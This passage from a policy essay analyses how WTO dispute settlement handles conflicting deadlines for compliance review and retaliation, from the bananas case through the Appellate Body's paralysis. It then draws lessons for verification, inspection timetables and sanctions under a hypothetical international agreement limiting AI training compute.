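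In the report on that request, the WTO's *European Communities* (1999), the panel refused to presume that the EC's new rules were lawful. It agreed that a member's rules are not normally presumed unlawful, but held that a member's failure to challenge a measure does not amount to acceptance. The same three panelists had just found against the new rules in Ecuador's case, so they could not presume them lawful here. They also noted that the EC had described its changes in a single summary paragraph, which was too little to support a finding that it had complied.

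The panel left open whether an accused state may ever start a review of its own conduct. India had argued that an accused state should be able to do so as a sign of good faith. Japan pointed out that a panel cannot easily test a claim if the other side stays away. The panel could not compel the complainants to appear, but it was willing to consider an accused state's request for review in a suitable case, particularly if the request clearly asked for an examination of the new measures.

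On 19 April, day 108, the DSB authorised the United States to retaliate up to $191.4 million a year, and 100% duties on selected European goods followed. At the arbitrators' figure, the regime cost the United States about $524,000 a day, or roughly $57 million over the 108 days. That daily loss was constant, but an AI agreement could not count on the harm from delay growing so steadily. In 108 days, the 10,000 chips in the warehouse would perform about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 37 times the limit in MIRI's drafts, and the state that ran them would have the trained model. The bananas case shows how the deadlines can conflict, but it is little help in judging how much delay an AI agreement could tolerate.

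### The American customs measure of March 1999

The United States acted before 19 April. The arbitrators missed their deadline on 2 March, and from the next day the US Customs Service required larger bonds from importers of listed European goods. A bond guarantees that the importer will pay whatever duties turn out to be owed. Importers had to either post a bond for the full value of each shipment or add 10% of the value of the previous year's imports of those goods to a standing bond. The list covered goods worth $520 million a year, an amount the arbitrators later reduced.

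American officials said openly that they wanted to preserve the right to charge 100% duties from 3 March, whenever the decision came. This was a middle course between retaliating at once and doing nothing. Importers had to pay for the guarantee, but whether they owed the duties depended on the outcome. Under the hypothetical treaty between A and B, State A might take a similar step on the day its deadline expired.

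The EC requested consultations the next day, and the DSB set up a panel on 16 June 1999. The panel ruled against the United States in a report published on 17 July 2000. It found that the United States had sought redress for a breach without following the Understanding, had suspended concessions without permission while the arbitration was still running, and had decided for itself that the new banana rules were unlawful.

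Both sides appealed parts of the ruling, and the WTO Appellate Body reported on 11 December 2000. It upheld the finding under Article 21.5, because on 3 March nobody had yet determined through WTO procedures whether the new regime complied. The United States had not contested the findings that it had acted unilaterally and retaliated without permission. The Appellate Body thought these findings might be the most significant part of the case.

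The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding of a violation of Article 23.2(a), the specific ban on deciding a breach unilaterally, because the EC had never properly argued the point. It also reversed two findings on tariffs, because the panel had judged the bonds by the lawfulness of duties that were not part of the case.

The ruling had almost no practical effect. The United States had lifted the bond requirements by 19 April 1999, after 47 days, and the Appellate Body made no recommendation about a measure that no longer existed. According to a July 2000 report on the website of IATP, an American institute for farm and trade policy, the US trade office conceded that the panel thought the United States had "acted prematurely" and noted that it did not have to do anything in response.

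The United States may even have kept the 3 March start date it set out to protect. When it imposed the 100% duties on 19 April, it applied them to goods that had entered since 3 March. The EC objected that WTO permission is not retroactive. The Appellate Body treated the April duties as a separate measure outside the panel's remit, so it did not rule on whether the United States could backdate them.

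The arbitrators' decision of April 1999 did not excuse what the customs service had done in March. Under the Understanding, a state can be right about a breach and still break the rules by acting before someone else has confirmed it. But it took 21 months to confirm that the United States had acted too early, and there was no penalty. This would probably have done little to deter a government considering a similar step.

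### Two readings of the same articles

The United States argued that the deadline was binding. Article 22.2 does not mention the compliance review, it said, and every deadline in Article 22 runs from the end of the reasonable period. If the drafters had wanted retaliation to wait for another proceeding, they would have chosen a different starting point. A separate 90-day review would also make reverse consensus unusable, because the review would end after the 30 days in which reverse consensus applies. Consultations, which the EC said had to come first, would add another 60 days.

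This reading still allows a check before any retaliation. The United States argued that the phrase "these dispute settlement procedures" in Article 21.5 is broad enough to include arbitration under Article 22. After the complainant requests permission to retaliate, a losing party that believes it has complied can object to the amount, and the arbitrators will examine its new rules before the complainant may act. The difficulty is that the losing party has to ask for this check, which is quick and final.

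The EC argued that the review had to come first. Under Article 21.5, a disagreement about compliance "shall be decided" through dispute settlement, which the EC took to mean an ordinary panel. Article 23 forbids members to decide a breach for themselves, so a complainant that asked to retaliate before the review would be acting only on its own opinion. The arbitrators' job was to measure the harm, and the EC thought them badly placed to rule on compliance as well. Nobody can appeal their decision, other members have no right to take part, and the DSB does not adopt the result, so an accused state would have to mount a full defence without the usual safeguards.

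Several other governments took a similar view. India called retaliation a conditional right. It said a complainant first had to go through the Article 21.5 review, which could be appealed, unless the loser admitted that it had not complied. India later added that complainants would bypass that review if arbitrators could judge compliance. Japan also wanted the review first, but it criticised the complainants that had stayed away from the EC's panel and still asserted that the EC was in breach.

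The obvious weakness of the EC's reading is that it makes the 30-day window useless whenever the loser has changed something and the complainant is not satisfied. In the proceeding it had started itself, the EC avoided this problem by treating the meaning of the Article 22 deadlines as outside the panel's remit. Ecuador, which had used the review, told the Appellate Body that the conflicting time frames could neither excuse unilateral action nor deprive a member of its right to retaliate. That principle is hard to disagree with, but the articles do not explain how to put it into practice.

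Gorbylev and Novaković report that the legal scholar Petros Mavroidis tried to reconcile the provisions. In his reading, if the loser has done nothing, the complainant's 20 days run from the end of the reasonable period. If the loser has changed its rules and the parties disagree about the result, the 20 days start when the review ends with a finding against the loser. Both articles then have a purpose, and the complainant doesn't lose its right by waiting. But Article 22 contains only the first starting date, so Mavroidis has to supply the second himself.

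Kym Anderson, one of the three arbitrators, later warned that if the matter were left as it was, the period for requesting retaliation would expire before a panel ruled that a reform was inadequate. The loser could then make another small change and face another review, in what he called an "endless loop of litigation". He thought that Mavroidis's reading would still allow endless inadequate reforms. But the loser would have less to gain from them, because the retaliation would stay in place until a reform satisfied the complainant or a panel.

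The American reading fits the deadlines better, while the European one fits the ban on unilateral decisions better. The arbitrators respected most of both by checking compliance before they authorised anything and letting the American request stand in the meantime. This worked only because the DSB had appointed the same people to all three proceedings and because missing their own deadline had no consequences.

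### Why the Appellate Body left the choice to the members

The customs case seemed to offer a chance to settle the question. In July 2000 the panel endorsed the arbitrators' approach. It reasoned that arbitrators who may compare the level of retaliation with the level of harm must be able to decide whether there is any harm, and therefore whether the losing party has complied. The EC appealed. The United States agreed with the panel on the substance but said the panel should not have ruled on the question.

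The WTO Appellate Body declared that the panel's statements had no legal effect, because the customs measure took effect on 3 March 1999 and the arbitrators did not circulate their decision until 9 April. The arbitrators' powers therefore could not affect whether the earlier measure was lawful. The Appellate Body neither approved nor rejected what the arbitrators had done.

The Appellate Body acknowledged the wider problem, agreeing with the United States that Articles 21.5 and 22 are not a "model of clarity" and noting that eleven members had proposed amendments on 10 October 2000. But it considered that choosing between the two orders would change the rules. Panels and the Appellate Body may clarify the existing text, but only the members can amend the Understanding or adopt a binding interpretation of it. The panel that heard the EC's request had taken the same position in April 1999,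 when it left the relationship between the articles to the members' review of the Understanding.

This restraint is understandable, because either answer would have denied one side something it could claim to have negotiated, either the complainant's guaranteed permission or the respondent's full review with an appeal. But changing the text required the agreement of governments that could expect to be complainants in some disputes and respondents in others. When Gorbylev and Novaković wrote in 2013, the members had not amended the two articles, and governments that wanted a clear sequence had to agree on one in each dispute.

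## How trade agreements repaired the order, and how appeals can stall it

Because the WTO's members never amended the two articles, governments in dispute began to agree on the order between themselves. After a ruling, the winner and the loser sign a short agreement on when the compliance review takes place, when the winner asks for permission to retaliate, and which objections each side gives up. Malaysia and the United States notified the WTO of one in January 2000, nine months after the bananas decision. By 2019, disputing members had signed more than 30.

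The agreements removed the conflict between deadlines in the disputes they covered. They also required retaliation to wait until the review ended. Since December 2019, a party that dislikes a review's result has been able to stall retaliation by appealing to a court that has no judges to hear the case.

### Two ways to keep the right alive

In one type of agreement, the complainant waits for the result of the review before it asks for permission to retaliate, and the loser promises not to object that the 30 days have passed. *The Relationship Between the DSU Articles 21(5) and 22* (Zdravković, 2022) reports that the bananas arbitrators thought a complainant that missed the 30 days would lose its right to near-automatic permission, so the complainant needs this promise. The promise binds only the loser, so if ordinary consensus applies after day 30, any other member could still block the request,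 though it would rarely have a reason to.

In the other type, both proceedings start together, and the parties then suspend the arbitration over the amount until the review ends. Canada and the United States did this in a dispute over American duties on softwood lumber. Their agreement was published as the WTO's *Understanding between Canada and the United States Regarding Procedures* (2005). The United States had until 17 December 2004 to comply and announced that day that it had complied. Canada disagreed on 30 December. The two governments signed the agreement on 14 January 2005, day 28 of the 30-day period.

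On the same day, Canada was to ask the DSB for a compliance panel and for permission to retaliate. The United States promised to accept the panel and to object to the amount of retaliation. The objection helped Canada because it moved the retaliation request into arbitration, so the request would not lapse after day 30. The parties agreed that they would then ask for the arbitration to "be suspended until adoption by the DSB" of the result of the review. If the DSB found that the United States had not complied, either side could restart the arbitration. If it found that the United States had complied, Canada would withdraw its request.

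The agreement allowed 90 days for the panel, 90 for an appeal and 60 for the arbitration, a total of 240 days, not counting the gaps between them. The parties promised only to "cooperate to enable" these deadlines, so there was no consequence if the panel was late. They also promised "not to raise any procedural objection to any of the steps".

The American promise to accept the panel at the first meeting also saved time. In a dispute over cotton subsidies, Brazil requested a compliance panel against the United States on 18 August 2006. According to USTR's *Subsidies on Upland Cotton*, the DSB deferred that request at its first meeting and agreed to a second request on 28 September, 41 days after Brazil's first.

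Brazil's claim had by then been waiting for over a year. Brazil had asked for permission to retaliate on 5 July 2005 and signed an agreement on procedure with the United States three days later. The DSB eventually gave permission, but according to a letter on the USTR website, the two countries later settled and Brazil would not use that permission. A complainant can also agree to pause a case in return for a promise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *WTO Dispute Settlement*, the EU and Japan agreed in 2010 to suspend arbitrations against the United States, on the understanding that it would soon resolve the outstanding issues in its anti-dumping rules.

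The loser has a reason to sign such an agreement, because without one a careful complainant will file before day 30 anyway, and the loser will then face a quick arbitration that it cannot appeal. If it signs, it gets a full review and can appeal. The complainant accepts a delay, and in return the loser promises not to challenge its claim on procedural grounds. If the complainant's right simply lapsed on day 30, the loser would do better to refuse and wait.

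Some scholars argue that the many agreements have created a binding custom. Zdravković disagrees, because each agreement involves only the parties to one dispute. He thinks the practice would become law only through a step such as a binding interpretation of the two articles, which the members could adopt by a three-quarters majority. Until then, every complainant needs the consent of the state it accuses.

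### The proposal to write the order into the treaty

Fourteen WTO members, later joined by two more, presented a proposed amendment at the 2001 ministerial conference in Doha. Japan submitted a revised version the following year, in the WTO's *Negotiations on Improvements and Clarifications of the Dispute Settlement Understanding* (2002). The revised version would have added an Article 21 bis on compliance reviews and rewritten Article 22 to match.

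Under this text, a complainant that disputes the loser's new rules may ask for permission to retaliate only after the review has produced a report. The guarantee of near-automatic permission no longer expires after 30 days. It applies at whichever meeting the complainant requests, so the complainant does not lose it by waiting for the review.

The text also requires the loser to notify the DSB, twenty days before its time to comply runs out, of the measures it has taken or expects to take. If the loser never claims to have complied, the complainant can ask to retaliate without any review. This is close to Mavroidis's reading of the existing articles.

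The table applies the proposed deadlines to a case in which the complainant acts as early as the text allows and the losing party waits as long as it can. Day 0 is again the end of the reasonable period.

| Day | What the proposal provides |
|---|---|
| −20 | The loser must notify its measures |
| −10 | The complainant may ask for a compliance panel, with no consultations first |
| 0 | The DSB sets up the panel unless it decides by consensus not to |
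| 90 | The panel's report is due, and the complainant may ask to retaliate |
| 100 | The DSB adopts the report and permits retaliation, unless the loser appeals or disputes the amount |
| 145 | The arbitrators' decision is due, if the loser disputed only the amount |
| 190 | Latest end of an appeal lodged on day 100 |

A losing party that fails the review gets no second period to comply. This would have addressed part of Kym Anderson's worry about endless litigation, because the party could no longer gain more time by making another small change to the rules.

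The idea had wide support. Japan noted that the EC's proposal adopted Japan's basic approach to sequencing and many of its elements. The two texts still differed on whether consultations had to come before a review, whether the loser had to offer compensation, and whether the arbitrators should calculate the harm earlier in the process. None of these differences looks impossible to resolve.

However, the members were negotiating sequencing together with the rest of the Understanding, including the rights of third countries and special treatment for developing countries. Balás (2003), in *Special Session of the Dispute Settlement Body*, reported that the negotiators had met formally 13 times since February 2002. A later chairman, Saborío Soto (2008), in *Special Session of the Dispute Settlement Body*, was consulting on draft legal text for every issue under negotiation. By December 2015,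 the talks had moved from legal drafting back to concepts, and Saborío Soto (2015), in a report of the same title, described participants as building convergence "at the conceptual level".

The members never reached consensus. The side agreements probably made the problem less urgent, since a government that needed a clear order in a dispute could usually negotiate one. A government could also expect to be the complainant in some disputes and the accused in others. In 1999 the United States, as a complainant, argued that retaliation did not have to wait for a separate review. In a later dispute with Mexico over tuna, the United States was the accused, and it argued that each new change to its rules required a new review before any retaliation. Zdravković reports that the arbitrators rejected this argument in 2017, because repeated reviews could "in theory effectively thwart" a complainant's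 attempt to get permission to retaliate.

How much this matters depends on how often losing parties resist. *Beyond Retaliation* (Taylor, 2017) quotes an estimate that members comply with 85 to 95% of rulings. It also examines eleven disputes that reached the retaliation stage and finds that losing parties used the rules to avoid compliance for long periods, in some cases permanently. The duty to report progress does little alone to stop this. In December 2025, the United States submitted addendum 266 to its status report on a steel dispute with Japan and had still not fully complied with the ruling, according to USTR's *Statements by the United States* (2025).

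### Who may start the review, and how long it takes

Under Japan's text, only the complainant can request the first compliance review, so a losing party that has complied must wait for the complainant to act. The EC tried to avoid such a wait in December 1998 by requesting a panel on its own banana rules.

Some regional trade agreements avoid the problem. Law Insider's *Examination of Implementation* reproduces a clause under which either party may ask the original panel to review compliance once the time to comply has expired, so an accused state can clear its name even if the accuser doesn't want a review. The panel must convene within 15 days and report within 30 days of its first meeting, so the review takes about half the WTO's 90 days.

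The trade agreement between the Southeast Asian countries, Australia and New Zealand lets the parties to a dispute change most deadlines by mutual agreement, as long as the change does not harm the rights of third parties (AANZFTA, 2024). WTO members had to improvise this flexibility. It helps when both governments want an orderly procedure, but an accused state that benefits from a deadline can refuse to move it.

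Shorter deadlines also require people who are free to meet them. Under the lumber agreement, the original panelists would hear both proceedings if possible, and either side could ask the WTO's director-general to replace anyone who was unavailable. The EC had complained in a 2002 reform paper that qualified panelists were becoming harder to find. It said that compliance reviews and arbitrations were taking up more of their time as their use grew, and that choosing a panel took longer as a result.

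### Appeals to a court with no judges

The Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. From 2017 the United States vetoed every new appointment. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members expired, and the third left on 30 November 2020.

The *U.S. Trade Representative Report on the WTO Appellate Body* lists several U.S. complaints about the body's conduct, including that it exceeded the mandatory 90-day limit on appeals. The Understanding provides no consequence for a late report, so a member that objected to the delays could only protest or, as the United States did, veto appointments to the Appellate Body.

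The members kept the right to appeal even though nobody could hear the appeals. The DSB cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so the losing party can appeal and leave the report without legal effect. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". A losing party can block the result of a compliance review this way, as well as an original ruling.

These agreements can therefore work against the country that brought the complaint. If Canada and the United States had signed their lumber agreement in 2020, the arbitration would have stayed suspended until the DSB adopted the result of the review. The United States could have lost before the panel, appealed, and kept the arbitration suspended indefinitely. Canada might have relied on the agreement's last clause, which let either party take any step to protect its rights, but the United States would probably have replied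 that this went against what they had agreed.

Japan's proposed Article 21 bis would have fixed the deadline that expires too early, but it would also have let one party stall retaliation. It barred the DSB from considering a request to retaliate until the DSB had adopted the Appellate Body's report on any appeal. A losing party that had made some change to its rules could therefore have appealed and blocked retaliation for as long as the Appellate Body stayed empty. The existing text at least lets a complainant file its request within 30 days and argue about the review later.

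Canada and Australia had chosen a safer formula in an older dispute over Australian restrictions on salmon imports. They agreed to freeze the arbitration only until the compliance panel reported. If the panel found a breach, Canada could restart the arbitration even if Australia appealed. Retaliation would still follow an independent check, but an appeal could not delay it.

Members kept signing agreements after the blockage began. The WTO's *Understanding between Brazil and Japan regarding procedures under articles 21 and 22* (2019) is dated 27 December 2019, less than three weeks after the Appellate Body lost its quorum.

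### What a complainant could do without an appeal court

Zdravković considers two solutions. In the first, the complainant starts a review and may seek retaliation if the review, including any appeal, runs past the time limits in the Understanding. Those limits are 90 days for the panel, plus any extension it has announced, and 60 to 90 days for the Appellate Body. In the second, the complainant may skip the review while the blockage lasts.

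He prefers the second. A complainant that starts a review may lose, perhaps because the panel made a mistake, and then have no court to appeal to. This is a disadvantage, but the loser of the original case bears the same risk. If neither side can appeal, one independent check still seems better than none.

Zdravković admits that his solution could let a complainant punish a state that has complied. If the Appellate Body later returned and cleared the accused, it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for the wrongful sanctions. He considers this danger serious partly because he thinks the arbitrators may set only the amount of retaliation and cannot examine whether the accused has complied. However, the arbitrators in the bananas dispute did examine compliance. If others follow them, the accused will still get a faster but less complete check before retaliation begins.

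Complainants can also exploit the blockage. If a review finds, after retaliation has begun, that the accused has complied, the complainant can appeal that finding to the empty court and keep its sanctions in place.

On 30 April 2020, 19 members set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), and seven more joined later. As *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains, the participants promise not to appeal to the Appellate Body until it is working again. Their appeals go to arbitrators instead, under an article of the Understanding that already allows arbitration by mutual agreement.

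The MPIA solves the problem for disputes between its participants. The United States was not among the founders, and any WTO member that wants to keep the option of appealing into the void can stay out, so the states most likely to stall have the least reason to join.

In 2021 the EU added a threat of retaliation by amending its enforcement regulation. It may now retaliate if it has won before a panel and the loser has not agreed to arbitrate the appeal but appeals to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. The EC condemned the United States in March 1999 for retaliating without the DSB's permission. The EU would also be acting without that permission, but only after a panel had ruled in its favour.

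Negotiations to restore appeals had been stalled for two years by June 2026, according to Kanth (2026), in *WTO*. The DSB's chairman, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil, called a meeting for 23 June to restart the talks. The latest draft, from December 2024, would limit appeals to points that materially affect what the loser has to do, give panels a better chance to correct errors before issuing a final report, and clarify the deadlines. It does not settle what form an appeal should take. Most members want to keep the main features of the old system, and Egypt, India and South Africa have insisted on restoring the Appellate Body.

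Governments still bring cases. Raja (2026) reports in *Trade* that Brazil began one against the United States in July 2026 over additional duties on Brazilian goods. If Brazil wins before a panel, the United States could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot currently hear appeals, unless the two countries agree otherwise or WTO members restore the body first.

### What a compute agreement could borrow

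The drafters of a compute agreement could follow Article 21 bis and have the right to impose a sanction begin when a breach is found. In the hypothetical treaty between A and B, State A's 30 days to respond would then start when the deciding body found a breach, and A would no longer need to suspend its obligations on day 29 as a precaution. A could achieve much the same result by filing early and freezing the claim, as Canada did, but only if B cooperated after the dispute had begun.

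A compute agreement should not rely on that cooperation. WTO members face each other in many disputes and may accept a fair procedure in one because they will want it in the next. If B believes that a single secret training run could give it a lasting lead, it has much less reason to care about future disputes. The parties would therefore have to agree on the order before anyone is under suspicion.

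The time limits would have to be far shorter than those in trade. The 10,000 chips in the warehouse would perform about 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations in the 240 days of the lumber timetable, or 83 times the ceiling in MIRI's drafts. Even during the 45-day review in the regional clause, they could perform 16 times the ceiling. A site with 1,000 chips would exceed the ceiling by about half in that time, so a 45-day deadline might be tolerable for small sites. Inspectors who only have to count chips should be faster than trade panels, which spend much of their time on legal arguments about complicated regulations.

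A time limit also needs a consequence. The salmon formula is the most promising model for appeals, because the first finding takes effect at once and the accused can appeal while it complies. Under this formula, a wrongly accused B loses some weeks of computing, whereas suspending the finding during an appeal would let a guilty B finish its run.

A default rule is harder to write for cases where nobody makes even a first finding. If one side wins automatically when there is no reviewer, that side has a reason to block appointments. The agreement could make whichever side caused the vacancy lose, but someone would have to decide which side that was. It could also name substitutes in advance and let an outside official appoint them, as the lumber agreement did with the WTO's director-general. Arms control and other security agreements have their own default rules for a body that cannot decide.

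The trade system would have a weakness even with a working court and short deadlines, because a losing member must end its breach but does not have to undo the economic damage it has already caused (Matsushita, Schoenbaum and colleagues, 2015, *Enforcement of WTO Obligations*). Japan warned in its 2002 paper that this invites "hit-and-run" violations, in which a government breaks a rule, gets the benefit and stops before the ruling. It gave the example of a subsidy, which is hard to take back once paid. Japan proposed that if a government repeated a measure already found unlawful under the same law, the new measure should be presumed unlawful unless the government proved otherwise. A completed training run resembles the subsidy, because B could shut down the warehouse on the day of the finding, comply fully from then on, and keep the model.

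## From a suspicion to an inspection report

In the WTO disputes, the losing government had published its new rules, and the panel only had to decide whether those rules were lawful. In a dispute over AI compute, State B may deny that a forbidden training run exists, so State A and the inspectors have to establish the facts first. Their evidence may come from chip inventories, power meters, computer logs, employees or spies.

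### What each kind of evidence can prove

Inspectors need to know where the chips are and what they are computing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to find out. A government can use five of them without the suspect's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records. These can point to a large undeclared site but are less able to show what software runs there.

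Chip records are the most direct evidence of an undeclared site. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose counting chips at the factory or in a first round of inspections, then tracking them with cameras or with location reports from the chips themselves. They expect this to work better than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could start counting immediately if governments let them in, while location reports require chips with better protection against tampering. If the serial numbers in a data centre don't match the declared inventory, inspectors know a chip is missing or undeclared, but not what it computed.

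Power use is less conclusive. An inspector who knows how much energy the warehouse used can estimate the computation done there, but must assume what share of their peak speed the chips achieved. For 10,000 chips running for 30 days, the estimate is 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30% of peak speed and 1.3 × 10²⁵ at 50%. If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, the same energy reading could mean either compliance or a breach. Wasil and colleagues think that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone can distinguish training from other work if the suspect is a well-resourced state, though temporary access to the code would help.

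A workload log records which programs ran on which chips and for how long. Inspectors can use it for "compute accounting", in which they add up the declared work and check whether enough chip time is left over for a violation. The warehouse has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. At 40% of peak performance, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's drafts, takes about 690,000 chip-hours. B would therefore have to account for more than 90% of the available chip-hours before the inspectors could rule out a forbidden run. If B accounted for less, the log would show only that B had room for a violation.

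The log may also be false. To test it, inspectors can choose random segments of the declared work, rerun them on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results. If 5% of the segments are false, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Governments would first have to build such a computer, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Honestly reported results can differ too, because rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list six such obstacles to reproducing a finished model's output, and think engineers can remove all six with fairly simple methods. Their report, a RAND working paper, draws on 18 expert interviews and had not yet been formally peer reviewed.

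Re-running work also requires the original data. Baker and colleagues suggest companies could store sensitive data for only a short period, perhaps days, to protect privacy. If B has ten days to answer a complaint, its companies could lawfully delete the data before an inspector asks for them. An agreement should therefore stop routine deletion as soon as a state files a complaint.

Employees can explain what a site is for, which inspectors cannot learn by counting chips. Baker and colleagues write that researchers, managers and officials might know about a false declaration at a known site. If the site is hidden, builders, maintenance staff, suppliers and accountants might also know about it. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chooses loyal staff. Rewards can attract false allegations, so Baker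 and colleagues suggest paying them only after independent confirmation.

Intelligence agencies can look for every kind of violation and may not need the suspect's cooperation. But their evidence is harder for third parties to check, which is a problem when A has to convince a council.

Few figures exist for how quickly this evidence would arrive. States could submit declarations every few months or every few days, and Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of checking them would rise roughly in proportion to the frequency of checks. Some tools do not exist yet, such as a secure processor that would attach to an AI chip and could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expect the vast majority of the methods they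 review to need years of research.

### Why one alarm should not trigger a sanction

If violations are rare, most alarms will be false even when the checks are accurate. Suppose one check in 1,000 concerns a real violation, and checks detect 90% of violations and raise a false alarm in 1% of compliant cases. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the rates for an AI agreement.

In 100,000 checks there are 100 violations and 99,900 compliant cases. The inspectors get 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so an alarm is correct about 8% of the time. If they run a second, independent check with the same error rates on every case that raised an alarm, 81 violations and about 10 compliant cases raise an alarm again. A case that raises both alarms is a violation about 89% of the time.

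| Result | Violations | Compliant cases | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check raises an alarm | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Independent second check agrees | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Second check agrees, but 10% of the false alarms have a cause that affects both checks | 81 | 109 | 43% |
| Second check always repeats the first result | 90 | 999 | 8% |

The same calculation works for other starting points:

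odds of a violation after an alarm = odds before × detection rate / false-alarm rate

With these rates, each independent alarm multiplies the odds of cheating by 90. The starting odds are 1 to 999 in a routine check, but much higher if A already has reasons to suspect the site. If A thinks cheating is 30% likely before the check, one alarm raises the probability to about 97%. An alarm at a site that A chose on good intelligence therefore deserves more weight than one from routine monitoring, provided A has not exaggerated its suspicion.

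The third row of the table is the most worrying for a negotiator. Suppose a clerk enters too few chips in B's declaration. The power readings will look too high for the declared hardware, and the workload log will not match it either, so one mistake sets off both alarms. Even if only a tenth of false alarms come from shared causes like this, two alarms together are still false more often than not.

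Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that are meant to be largely independent: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Their variety helps because a faulty sensor does not affect what an engineer tells an interviewer. But interviews and whistleblower programmes depend partly on the same staff, who may all have heard the same rumour. The deciding body should ask whether one error could have produced two alarms before counting them as two pieces of evidence.

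Even when the second check is independent, requiring both alarms means missing 19 of the 100 violations instead of 10. The second check also takes time, during which the run continues.

### Moving from a question to an investigation

Most alarms need a simple first check that can quickly rule out innocent explanations. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has such a rule for monitoring instruments at declared sites. According to the text published by FAS, the convention's staff must first find out whether an anomaly came from faulty equipment or from activity at the site. If they still can't explain it, they must establish the facts at once, with an on-site inspection if necessary.

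Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence about AI with increasingly severe steps, starting with a request for clarification. They point to the permanent consultative commissions of past arms control agreements, where experts from both sides could deal promptly with misunderstandings and technical violations.

Such an exchange could prevent many unnecessary inspections. In the invented example, suppose B's explanations resolve nine in ten false alarms and a cheating state never finds a convincing answer. About 100 false alarms would remain beside the 90 correct ones, raising the share of correct alarms from 8% to 47% before any inspectors travelled. The second assumption is optimistic, but even a partial improvement would save inspections.

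If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the inspectors can start a focused investigation. They might re-run a larger sample of the site's work, interview more of its staff or assign more analysts and satellites to it. Doing this at every site would be too expensive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, sometimes responds to a discrepancy by taking a new physical inventory of the plant, which is slow and costly. Baker and colleagues add that the prospect of such an investigation gives a state a reason to keep accurate records.

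The inspectors may then ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. A compliance test that usually gives only a yes or no could release more detail. More people could read B's declarations, starting with the employees whose work they describe. As a last resort, the inspectors could read the code themselves, although this would give up the confidentiality that made the agreement acceptable to B.

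Baker and colleagues set no deadlines for these steps, so a state could keep inspectors at the first step by answering each question slowly and incompletely. A treaty could make the next step automatic when a question goes unanswered. It would also have to limit how many alarms go further. At the invented error rates, a country that faced 1,000 checks a month would get about 11 alarms a month. If each led to a challenge inspection, the 20 inspections that MIRI's drafts allow per year would run out in less than two months.

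### The timetables in two arms control treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, both set deadlines for clarification and inspection. The convention's rules on suspected breaches are in *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the details of the inspection. The official text of the test-ban treaty comes from the CTBTO (2022), the organisation set up to verify it. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* covers how inspections are carried out.

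| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer another state's request for clarification | 10 days | 48 hours |
| Tell the suspected state about the inspection request | At least 12 hours before the team arrives | Within 6 hours |
| Council decision | Three-quarters of all members can stop the inspection within 12 hours | At least 30 members must approve it within 96 hours |
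| Inspectors reach the country | In the minimum time possible | Within 6 days of the request |
| Inspectors get access or start work | Within 108 hours of arrival | Within 72 hours of arrival |
| Length of the inspection | 84 hours, or longer if the inspected state agrees | 60 days, plus up to 70 if the council agrees |
| First report | 72 hours after the team's return | 25 days after approval |

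A state can ask for clarification directly or through the treaty's Executive Council. Going through the council adds up to two days for forwarding messages, so clarification can take 12 days under the convention and four under the test-ban treaty. In both treaties, a state may request an inspection without first asking for clarification. Under the test-ban treaty, however, the requesting state must explain why no clarification took place, and the suspected state still gets up to 72 hours to explain itself while the council considers the request.

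The treaties differ most in who can stop an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all council members vote against it within 12 hours, which they may do only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accusing and accused states take no part in that decision. Under the test-ban treaty, preparations stop unless 30 council members vote in favour of the inspection, and the accusing and accused states may speak but not vote.

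Test-ban inspectors send the council a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all council members votes within 72 hours to stop it. An opponent therefore needs a majority to end an inspection, whereas at the start it only had to keep 30 members from approving it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits how long a suspected state can argue about the boundaries of the site. The state has 24 hours from the inspectors' arrival to propose a different perimeter and 36 hours to bring them to the site. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the state's perimeter applies. That perimeter must include the whole area named in the request, so the state cannot use the dispute to shrink the inspection. The state must allow access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival. In the meantime,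 the inspectors watch the exits and can take samples outside the perimeter.

Drafters of a compute agreement could copy this method and end each argument with a deadline and a fixed outcome. They would need shorter deadlines, because the warehouse could pass the ceiling in MIRI's drafts well within 108 hours. The convention already sets shorter deadlines for declared industrial plants, where inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and get access after a briefing of no more than three hours. An AI agreement could probably meet similar deadlines at declared data centres. This would be harder at an undeclared warehouse, because the inspectors would have no site plan or earlier visit to rely on.

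Both treaties discourage reckless accusations. Under the convention, the council can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs of an abusive request. The Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) allows harsher penalties. If the council refuses or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, the accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the council can be suspended. An honest accuser whose suspicion turns out to be wrong isn't automatically penalized.

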